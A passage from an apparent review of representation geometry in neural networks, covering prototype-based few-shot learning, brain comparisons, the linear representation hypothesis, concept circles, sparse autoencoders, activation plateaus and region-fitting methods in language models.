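When there is no bias or overlap, m and D₁ appear in the formula only as a product. Spreading the same total variation over five times as many directions therefore helps as much as using five times as many examples.

Halving the radius in the example would make the signal four times as strong and reduce the error with one training example from 19% to about 0.02%. The prediction that tighter categories need fewer examples is therefore right only if "tighter" means a smaller radius relative to the distance between centroids, not fewer directions of variation.

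Spreading a category's variation over more dimensions helps learning from few examples but lowers capacity. Capacity concerns a boundary that has to put every example of many known categories on the correct side, so each direction of variation adds a constraint. Learning from few examples relies on uncertain estimates of two centroids, and the errors in those estimates matter less when they are spread over many dimensions. Sorscher and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning new categories quickly and storing many familiar ones.

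The number of dimensions also affects which learning rule works best. Instead of averaging the examples into a prototype, a learner can store every example and copy the label of the nearest one. In a ResNet-50, the number of examples this rule needed to outperform the prototype rule grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. When Sorscher and colleagues kept only each category's 20 main directions of variation, it needed about 7 examples, and with 40 directions it needed about 55.

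### Predictions for real categories

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on all pairs of the 1,000 new categories. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones even though real categories are not ellipsoids, so a category's finer shape apparently makes little difference to this kind of learning. In particular, the formula has no term for convexity, which was only weakly related to later accuracy in the study by Tětková and colleagues.

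The formula's predictions closely match the measured error, but they rely on each category's geometry as measured from 500 images, so someone with only five images of coatis could not have calculated the error in advance. The formula is also derived from the prototype rule, so the match mainly confirms that the formula's approximations hold for real data.

However, the surprising prediction that learning from few examples can produce far more errors for one category than for the other did hold. Suppose the dogs in the earlier example still have a squared radius of 4 but the cats have a squared radius of 2. With one example of each, a new dog has an average squared distance of 8 from the dog prototype but only 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 from the cat prototype. The rule would mislabel about 81% of dogs and almost no cats. With five examples of each, the error for dogs falls to about 12%. Among the real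 categories, with one example each of two flowers, plumbago and prairie gentian, the rule labeled 87% of the prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

Prototypes can also come from text. A separate model had assigned each English word a list of numbers based on which words occur together. Sorscher and colleagues used the names of the 1,000 trained categories to find the rotation, shift and overall change of scale that best aligned these lists with the image centroids. They then applied the same transformation to the lists for the new categories' names and used the results as prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than with one photograph. Such a transformation preserves relative distances, so the result supports Laakso and Cottrell's claim that separately trained networks can share an arrangement of concepts even when their axes differ.

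### Comparison with the visual cortex

The same formula applies to recordings from brains, with neurons or small volumes of brain tissue in place of units. Sorscher and colleagues used recordings from macaques that viewed 64 computer-generated objects. Prototypes from 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, gave 84% accuracy with five examples. On the same images, AlexNet reached 80% and ResNet-50 reached 93%.

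*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) extended the comparison to people, using brain scans of eight volunteers who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. The main analysis used the output of a neural network trained to predict each person's brain activity, which removes much of the random variation between repeated viewings. The measured activity itself gave lower signal-to-noise ratios but a similar overall pattern.

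Across regions of the human visual cortex, the SNR rose with the signal (correlation 0.48), which is the squared distance between centroids relative to the radius. The SNR tended to fall as dimension rose (−0.25). In the first half of the layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the SNR instead rose with dimension (0.40) and had no significant relationship with the signal (0.08).

In the networks' last layers, however, the signal rose sharply while dimension fell, much like in the brain. Sorscher and colleagues had also found that dimension grew in the early layers of their networks and shrank in the late ones. The final stages of an image classifier therefore pull categories apart, consistent with the 1991 simulations and neural collapse, but the improvement in earlier layers comes from spreading each category over more directions.

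St-Yves and colleagues also found that the signal and dimension rarely change independently. The average signal and average dimension of brain regions had a correlation of −0.86, and the two were also negatively correlated in networks with random weights. The table of errors above holds the signal fixed while dimension grows, which seldom happens in real systems. In the higher visual areas, the effects of changes in signal and dimension largely cancelled out, so accuracy varied little even though the geometry differed considerably between areas.

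It is unknown why brains and networks differ in this way. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that brain activity varies each time a person sees the same picture, and that using many dimensions could amplify this noise. The measurements are also uncertain, because each point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, which probably makes the dimension look smaller than it is. In the macaque recordings, dimension fell from a simulated early visual area to a middle one, then rose in the inferotemporal cortex. The human scans showed no such rise, possibly because of differences in species, choice of brain areas or recording method.

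## Directions, polytopes and curved surfaces in language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of categories, but a language model has to represent whatever a text is about. A single word can be plural, refer to an animal and express annoyance all at once. Researchers who study language models therefore usually describe a concept as a direction, since an activation can have components along many directions at the same time. Recent work also describes concepts using flat-sided shapes, called polytopes, and curves. These descriptions sometimes conflict with the view that categories are regions and sometimes restate it in other terms.

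### Concepts as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later. The idea goes back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. How well such steps solve analogies depends heavily on the test. A set of word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

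The strong form of the hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are directions. A single counterexample refutes this, and researchers have found several, including some recurrent networks that store a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. The weak form says only that some features are directions, so counterexamples can't refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing one feature at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset, and stating whether the claim is that the information is present or that the network uses it.

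In a language model trained on records of the board game Othello, whether a category forms a single region depends on how the category is defined. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. A black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's turns, so the activations for "black" fall into two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary, while those for "mine" form one simple region.

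The proofs that training favours linear representations cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem.

### Different meanings of "linear"

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. The versions they describe have different implications for regions:

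| Version | What stands for a concept | Implication for regions |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A fixed step between paired activations, such as from "king" to "queen" | One group is a shifted copy of the other, whatever its shape |
| Decoding | The weights of a linear probe | A flat boundary separates examples from non-examples |
| Superposition | One term in the sum that makes up an activation | Examples can spread widely as the other terms change |
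| Subspace | A flat set of two or more dimensions | The points can form any shape within it |

Evidence for one version does not automatically support another. Suppose the displacement that changes a concept and the probe weights that detect it are both (1, 1). If someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation, the displacement becomes (2, 1), but the weights have to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before, so the two no longer point in the same direction.

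Rescaling the axes of a space by different amounts changes angles and distances but keeps straight lines straight. A convex category therefore stays convex, but two concepts at right angles may not remain so. Claims about convexity thus depend less on the choice of axes than claims about angles or compactness.

### Animals, mammals and birds

Park, Choe and colleagues extended the hypothesis to categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). Their account concerns the last step of a language model, where a token's score is the dot product of the activation and the token's final-layer weights, called its *output vector*.

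Each yes-or-no attribute, such as "is an animal", also has a vector. According to Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, the dot product of this vector with a word's vector should reveal whether the word has the attribute. Adding it to an activation should make animal words more likely and leave unrelated matters alone. A category with several possible values, such as "kind of animal", is the polytope that has the values' vectors as its corners. Two kinds give a line segment and three give a triangle. (This polytope has nothing to do with the pieces on which a ReLU network acts as one linear map.)

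Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, −1, 0) for bird. Let the output vectors be (1, 1, 0) for "cat", (1, −1, 0) for "sparrow" and (0, 0, 1) for "hammer". The dot products then sort the words correctly:

| Word | With animal | With mammal | With bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. The steps from animal to bird and from mammal to bird are also at right angles to the animal vector.

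The right angles matter because they let a model change which kind of animal it predicts without changing whether it predicts an animal. If these three words are the whole vocabulary, an activation of (1, 1, 0) gives "cat" a probability of 79% and the other two words 11% each. Adding the step from mammal to bird, (0, −2, 0), swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "sparrow", so their total stays at 89%. Adding the animal vector to the original activation instead raises their total to 96%, and "cat" remains about 7.4 times as likely as "sparrow".

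Park and colleagues tested the prediction in Gemma and Llama 3 models using WordNet, a database that links specific English words (children) to more general ones (parents). They estimated a vector for each concept and measured the cosine of the angle between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. If the prediction is right, this cosine should be zero. Nava and Wyart later repeated the test in Gemma 2B. The cosines clustered near zero, but they moved well away from zero when each child was paired with a random parent.

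A triangle whose corners are mammal, bird and fish is evidence about the final layer's weights. It does not show where the activations for texts about animals lie, so it is not a concept region.

### Right angles that come free

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Gemma 2B's output vectors have 2,048 coordinates. The cosine between two random vectors with that many coordinates is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, in size, which puts the angle between them within about 1.3° of a right angle.

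Real output vectors are unevenly spread, because many share a few strong directions. Researchers who use this method therefore *whiten* them first by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. Finding two unrelated concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to separate them.

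The parent–child test's comparison with random parents is easy to pass, though the test looks more demanding. If a child and a wrong parent have unrelated vectors of equal length, their dot product is about zero. The step from the parent to the child then points partly opposite to the parent's vector, and the cosine between them is about −0.71. Lee and colleagues make the general point that wrong parents fail for a trivial reason.

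True pairs of category and sub-category can also pass the right-angle test for a trivial reason if each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. For example, four words with no geometric relation to one another could have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 0, 1, 0) for "sparrow" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "robin". The average for animals is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average for mammals is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from animals to mammals is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the animal average. A meaningless sub-category of "cat" and "robin" would pass too.

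Nava and Wyart, following Park and colleagues, estimated each concept from a random 70% of its words, chosen separately for parent and child. This reduces the overlap, but many words still contribute to both estimates. The example shows that a cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. It doesn't prove that the result is an artefact, because the published estimates aren't necessarily plain averages.

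A polytope can also appear almost automatically. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same framework to eight languages in three models. In Qwen3-4B, English, German, Dutch and Swedish formed the corners of a shape like a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to a vector for Germanic languages in general. The tetrahedron is to be expected, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form one, and four points in a space this large almost never lie in one plane.

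Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-right angles, so the departures from that pattern are more informative. They looked at which pairs overlapped most. The overlap followed known relationships between languages, and more closely related languages lay nearer to one another within each family's shape, which chance would not produce.

### Hierarchy from word counts

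The hierarchy may come from a simple fact about text: words for closely related things tend to appear near each other. Nava and Wyart start with a score for each pair of words. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur together, the score is

(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts scores 0, and a pair that occurs together twice that often scores about 0.67. *Word2vec*, an older method that gives each word one vector, in effect chooses vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as its number of dimensions allows.

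In WordNet, the average score fell roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. The fitted curve, 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for words d links apart, gives 0.57 for one link and 0.17 for two. "Animal" is one link from both "mammal" and "bird", so its dot product with each would be 0.57, and its dot product with the difference between them would be 0. The step from mammal to bird is at right angles to "animal" only because "animal" has the same score with both words.

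The theory also predicts which distinctions will be most prominent. Take a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The direction that accounts for most of the variation gives all the words the same sign, so it doesn't separate the branches. The next one separates the plant words from the animal words, and later ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With the fitted curve, the plant–animal split has a variance of about 2.7 and each finer split about 1.8, because all the words below "organism" contribute to the broad split. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits run from broad to fine in any complete two-way tree if scores are positive and fall with distance.

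The researchers then sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did with the words shuffled. Vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, also reproduced the parent–child result, with cosines close to but not exactly zero.

Hierarchical geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that the organisation may be useful but "is not driven by" its function. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that word counts are enough to produce the pattern. They have not shown that Gemma acquired it this way, and they leave the training of transformers as an open problem. Word counts and function are also hard to separate as explanations in a language model,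 because its function is to predict which words occur together.

How often two words occur together in the training data may help explain which relations become linear. Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues. In that study, a linear map could turn the representation of a country into that of its capital, but could not do the same for a company and its chief executive. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together. It remains unclear whether this frequency is the cause.

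Geometry that comes from word co-occurrence can still be useful. In the work by Sorscher and colleagues, vectors based on co-occurrence could stand in for photographs as prototypes of new image categories. But this origin suggests looking elsewhere for what a large network contributes. The obvious place is context, because a token's activation changes with the surrounding text while its output vector stays the same.

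In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into short prompts that drew attention to, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in how the prompts shifted the words' representations. One direction would account for all of it if each prompt added the same vector to every word. Hu and colleagues also report that different models arrange concepts in similar ways, that word co-occurrence cannot fully explain this similarity, and that the similarity collapses when they scramble the context.

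### Days of the week and other curves

Some concepts have an order that a set of separate corners does not capture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues report that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Lee and colleagues place these circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

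A circle suits the days of the week because it keeps Sunday next to Monday, while a line numbered from 0 to 6 would put them at opposite ends. On a circle of radius 1, the days are about 51.4° apart, so the distance is 0.87 between neighbours and 1.95 between days three steps apart. Adding the same vector can't move every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. But a rotation by 51.4° does this for every day, and a layer can rotate activations with ordinary weights.

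Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, while Yao and colleagues consider it compatible with linearity. They disagree about which version of the hypothesis is meant. A circle is not a single direction, but it does lie in a two-dimensional subspace.

The circle also limits which categories a flat boundary can pick out. A straight line across the circle cuts off a run of neighbouring days, so it can separate the weekend from the other five days but not Tuesday and Thursday from the rest, because Wednesday lies between them. If the seven days were the corners of a six-dimensional simplex, all equally far apart, a flat boundary could separate any group of them. These differences are testable, though a model could store other facts about the days in other dimensions.

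Word counts can also produce circles. If the score for two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the natural axes for the resulting vectors are sines and cosines, and two of these trace a circle. Nava and Wyart cite work that uses this kind of argument to explain circles of months and maps of cities.

A curve or surface that connects the values of a concept is often called a *concept manifold*. It differs from an object manifold, the cloud of points for a single category. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, points out that the shape of such a curve determines what a linear probe can read from it. Suppose a model placed 1975, 1985 and 1995 at −1, 0 and 1 on a straight line. A single threshold could separate earlier years from later ones, but it couldn't pick out 1985. If the line bends so that the points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1,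 1), the rule "second coordinate below 0.5" picks out 1985 alone. Bending turns a section in the middle of a line into a region that a flat boundary can separate. (Zucchet and colleagues' proof about tied tokens uses the same trick with higher powers.)

Modell looked for such curves in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The method searches for any smooth function of the date or location that a linear function of the activation can predict. Flat boundaries could roughly separate the decades, and many of the states, from one another. A decade is thus both a section of a curve and a region that a linear probe can mark off with a flat boundary.

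### How sparse autoencoders break up curves

Many of the directions that researchers report come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of vectors from a long list. Each vector is a *feature*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active for any one input. No feature can have a negative coefficient, so each acts like a direction along which a concept can be present to some degree.

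A circle does not fit this design well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three possible results:

- **Capture:** a few features span the plane of the circle, and together they reconstruct every day.
- **Shattering:** each feature is active on its own stretch of the circle, so there might be one for each day.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active on different stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

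To see which occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer had coordinates. For each known curve or surface, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape these reconstructed. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which indicates dilution. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

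These results make the distinction between directions and regions less clear. A feature that is active only for Tuesdays has a direction, but it also marks a patch in the plane of the circle, next to the patches for Monday and Wednesday. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the days by the most active feature, it divided into patches for different days. A list of features would present each one as an independent concept and leave out the order of the patches.

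Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can divide the same circle in different places, so their features can differ without either being wrong, and a "Tuesday" feature doesn't prove that the model treats Tuesday as a separate unit. Looking for features with similar directions doesn't reliably recover the circle. In a small comparison covering colours, days and temperatures, the groups were clearer from which features were active together than from the angles between features.

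When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from one day's centroid to the next day's, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the curves are not just artefacts of the plots.

### Drawing random points from a category

If a shape represents "animals", random points inside it should make a model mention many different animals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of finding such shapes for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The researchers drew random points from each shape and blended each point into a model's activations while the model answered an unrelated request. Another language model rated whether the concept appeared, how fluent the answer was, whether it followed the request and how varied the examples were. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

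| Source of the points, Gemma-3-1B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single direction (two methods) | 0.68 and 1.04 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 |
| Mixture of local regions | 1.40 |
| Flat subspace through the concept's centroid (five methods) | 1.54 to 1.59 |
| Random points around the centroid, in any direction | 1.39 |
| No intervention, but a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.98 |

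Most of the advantage of the flat subspaces came from their position. When Appapogu and colleagues centred the same subspaces on the origin instead of the concept's centroid, scores fell in all four models they tested. In Gemma-3-1B, even random points around the centroid did better than the single directions. This supports a description that includes a location, such as a region or prototype, over one that gives only a direction.

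This support is limited. Points near the centroid also resemble ordinary activations, while points around the origin may not, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the model less. Random points around the centroid did much worse in the other three models, where the choice of directions evidently mattered more. Each test used only five requests. In the larger models, asking for the concept worked better overall than all the methods.

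For the days of the week, a closed curve through the seven centroids scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace. In Qwen-3.5-4B the two were almost level, at 1.73 and 1.72. In Llama-3.1-8B the curve did worse, at 1.71 compared with 1.81. A flat subspace can contain the whole circle, so knowing the exact curve may add little when the only aim is to produce a variety of days.

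### Where a region and a direction are the same thing

For two categories, the region view and the direction view can give identical answers. In the earlier example, the nearest-prototype rule put the border between dogs and cats at x = 3. A linear probe pointing from dog to cat with a threshold of 3 gives the same border, so the probe's high accuracy cannot show which description is better.

With more categories, each cell of the nearest-prototype rule is the overlap of several such half-spaces, so a region is defined by a set of directions, each with a threshold. Similarly, each day on the circle has its own direction from the centre and a wedge around it.

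The descriptions differ in what they predict when an activation moves:

| Description | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Direction | The concept keeps getting stronger as the activation moves farther along the direction |
| Compact region | The concept weakens as the activation moves away from the centre, whichever way it goes |
| Polytope with right angles | Swapping one sub-category for another leaves the parent category unchanged |
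| Curve | The route between two distant values passes through the values between them |

The first two predictions differ for an activation at (50, 1), which is far past the cat prototype at (5, 1) in the direction away from dogs. If "cat" is a direction, this point should be more strongly cat-like than any real cat. If "cat" is a compact region, the point is outside it, even though the nearest-prototype rule still labels it "cat".

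## Experiments that move activations between regions

Measuring where activations lie cannot show whether later computation depends on the region they lie in. Suppose a layer has two units, with dogs near (1, 1) and cats near (5, 5), and the next layer gives the second unit a weight of zero. A linear probe on the second unit would separate dogs from cats perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output. An experiment can reveal this by changing the second unit's activation and checking that the output stays the same.

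Researchers make such changes with *activation patching*. They run a network on one input and record the activation at some layer. They then run it on a second input, replace the activation at that layer with the recorded one or any other list of numbers, and let the remaining layers finish. Any change in the output comes from the replacement, because nothing else differs. In the example, replacing (1, 1) with (1, 5) leaves the answer as "dog", while replacing it with (5, 1) can change the answer to "cat". Tětková and colleagues used this technique in classifiers to compute their Euclidean score.

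In a transformer, researchers usually replace part of the *residual stream*. The model passes this vector from layer to layer for each token, and each layer adds its result to it.

### From one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, compared prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model Qwen2-0.5B gives "quiet" as its top prediction after the first and "a" after the second. The experiment had four steps:

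1. Record the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt. Call the two activations A and B.
2. Take 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line from A to B.
3. Run the first prompt once for each point, with that point in place of A.
4. Measure how far the final layer's activation moves from its original value, as a fraction of how far it moves when B replaces A.

The fraction starts at 0 and ends at 1. The curve stayed almost flat, rose steeply, then flattened again, whereas an even response would have produced a straight line. The difference between the scores for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve, so the jump was a change in what the model predicted. Janiak and colleagues concluded that A and B lie in different *stable regions*, parts of activation space within which small changes barely alter the output. Later papers mostly call the flat stretches *activation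 plateaus*, and Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, treat plateaus and stable regions as the same thing.

To see whether the pattern was general, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the steepest slope of each curve. A straight line has a slope of 1, and at a slope of 10 the output would change completely over a tenth of the distance. The curves were steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Models with random weights produced nearly straight lines, so stable regions come from training, unlike the convex decision regions of a last layer. Replacing activations after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. GPT, Pythia,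 Phi and Llama models behaved similarly. Janiak and colleagues call Gemma a "notable exception" but do not describe it further.

The evidence linking these regions to meaning is weaker. Pairs of prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines in Qwen2-0.5B, and Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in one region. But an untrained model, which has no regions, also produces straight lines. Every curve is scaled to end at 1, so its shape doesn't show how much the output changed.

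Random pairs with slopes below 1.2 always shared their last token, while those with slopes above 10 did not. Janiak and colleagues count this as evidence that the regions correspond to meaning. Yet one low-slope pair consists of a text ending in "And when the" and another ending in "how much I am in the", which have little in common except the final word. After a single layer, the vector for the last token probably still mostly reflects that token. The experiment also replaces only the activation at the last position, so with unrelated prompts the model processes B's final token in A's context instead of reading all of B. The results are therefore better evidence of regions for tokens than of regions for meanings. A workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), calls the experiments preliminary.

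### How the plateaus form

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had earlier looked for plateaus in GPT-2 because a theory predicted them. The theory starts from *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, so the presence of one concept produces faint false readings of others. These errors could grow from layer to layer unless the model suppresses small signals, which would also suppress small changes to its activations.

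Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the process through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the edge between them, so no single layer produced the jump. A simple example shows how this can work. If 0 stands for the first prompt and 1 for the second, a layer that turns x into 3x² − 2x³ moves a point slightly towards the nearer end. Over three such layers, a point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04, while a point at 0.7 moves to 0.78, then 0.88, then 0.96.

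Transformer layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The curves barely changed when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the attention outputs constant along the path, but the plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant. A version of the model without the usual step that rescales activations gave almost the same curves as the original. However, the evidence comes from example prompts in one model, and some pairs of prompts showed no plateau.

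In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a vector added to the residual stream faded over the following layers, and the stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that later layers can partly repair some disturbances. It cautions that a change in the next-token prediction does not measure control over a longer text.

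Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect in the second-to-last layer. Their result narrows the Gemma exception but doesn't directly contradict it, because the method was different.

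Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also examined the shape of a plateau's edge. For example, one direction can represent gender and another wealth, each estimated from prompts that differ only in that respect. The directions are scaled so that moving 1 unit along either one alone reaches the edge. If only the total size of the change matters, moving 1 unit along an even mixture of the two also reaches the edge, which is then a circle. If the model responds to gender and wealth separately, the activation has to move farther along the mixture to reach the edge. They fitted the edge with the equation |x|^p + |y|^p = 1, which describes a circle when p is 2 and approaches a square as p grows.

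Typically, p was 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two concept directions reaches the edge at 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05 units, which is only about 5% farther than a single concept direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true difference is larger because their estimated directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, which makes the difference 12% to 15%. If they are right, concept directions help determine where a stable region ends, and the region and direction views partly merge.

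### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the basic units of a network's representations are polytopes, the regions on each of which a ReLU network acts as one linear map. These are much smaller than the stable regions described two years later.

Single units often have several unrelated meanings. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions are often clearer than units, but superposition makes some of them ambiguous too. Directions also fail to explain the effect of scale. When Black and colleagues scaled a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's classification changed to "cheetah", even though the direction of the activations stayed the same.

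Increasing an activation can change a network's label, even if the network has only one activation, h. For example, let the dog score be h and the cat score be 2·ReLU(h − 3). At h = 4 the scores are 4 and 2, so the label is "dog". At h = 8 they are 8 and 10, so the label is "cat". The label changes because the cat score rises twice as fast as the dog score once h exceeds 3.

Neighbouring polytopes differ by the switching of one unit, so they usually apply similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes. They wrote each polytope's on-off pattern as a string of ones and zeros, called a *spline code*, and tested three predictions:

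- **Small regions should have one meaning each.** Most clusters of activations or spline codes in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did. But directions extracted from the same networks also turned out to have largely consistent meanings, so this result does not favour polytopes over directions.
- **Boundaries should be denser between categories.** In a trained image classifier, the line between two images crossed more boundaries per unit of distance if the images came from different classes. The difference was "small, but significant", grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.
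- **Labels should change where boundaries are dense.** This held only partly. As Black and colleagues shrank an activation, it crossed a dense band of boundaries about halfway to the origin. As they enlarged it, the label often changed where boundaries were sparse.

The one-activation example shows how the third prediction can fail. Its only boundary is at h = 3, but the label changes at h = 6, inside a polytope.

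The proposal also has practical difficulties. There are too many polytopes to examine one by one. Clustering them puts each activation in a single cluster, so "brown dog" and "brown cat" might end up in separate clusters with nothing to show that both are brown. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes, and the polytope description does not cover attention, which multiplies activations from different tokens together.

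Stable regions appear to be far larger than polytopes. The layers of Qwen2 contain *gates*, units whose sign roughly corresponds to a ReLU's on-off state. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B differed in sign between the start and end of the path from A to B. The count was usually in the hundreds or thousands, while the output typically jumped only once. The count understates the switching because it leaves out gates in other layers and gates that switched and then switched back.

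Stable regions and polytopes may still be related. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that units switched more often over a given distance at the edge of a plateau than on either side, which fits the second prediction of the polytope lens. A stable region could then be a large group of polytopes whose maps lead to similar outputs, with polytope boundaries packed more densely around its edge.

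### Fitting regions to the activations

Neither approach provides a list of regions that a researcher could look through. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, produce one with an older statistical method, the *mixture of factor analysers*. A factor analyser describes a cloud of points by its centre, a few directions in which the points mainly vary, and some random noise in each coordinate. The mixture describes activation space as thousands of these clouds:

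1. Record a large number of activations from one layer.
2. Choose the number of regions, and use a standard clustering method to give each a starting centroid.
3. Give each region a *local subspace*, made up of ten directions in which its own points can vary.
4. Adjust the centroids, directions, noise and relative sizes of the regions until the mixture makes the recorded activations as probable as possible.
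5. For any activation, calculate each region's *responsibility*, the probability that the activation came from that region.

If region k has weight wₖ and gives the activation x a probability density of pₖ(x), its responsibility is

wₖpₖ(x) / [w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …].

Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has a dog region and a cat region of equal weight. The dog region has its centroid at (1, 1), with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The cat region has its centroid at (5, 1), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. A new activation at (3.2, 1) is 2.2 from the dog centroid and 1.8 from the cat centroid, so the nearest-prototype rule labels it "cat".

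But dogs vary more in that direction, so the activation is 1.1 standard deviations from the dog centroid and 1.8 from the cat centroid. The ratio of the two densities is e^(−1.1²/2) to e^(−1.8²/2), or 0.546 to 0.198, so the dog region's responsibility is 73%. If 3 of the 4 units of horizontal variance come from the region's local subspace and 1 from noise, the method attributes three quarters of the 2.2 units to ordinary variation among dogs. It then describes the activation as the dog centroid plus an offset of (1.65, 0), with 0.55 left over as noise.

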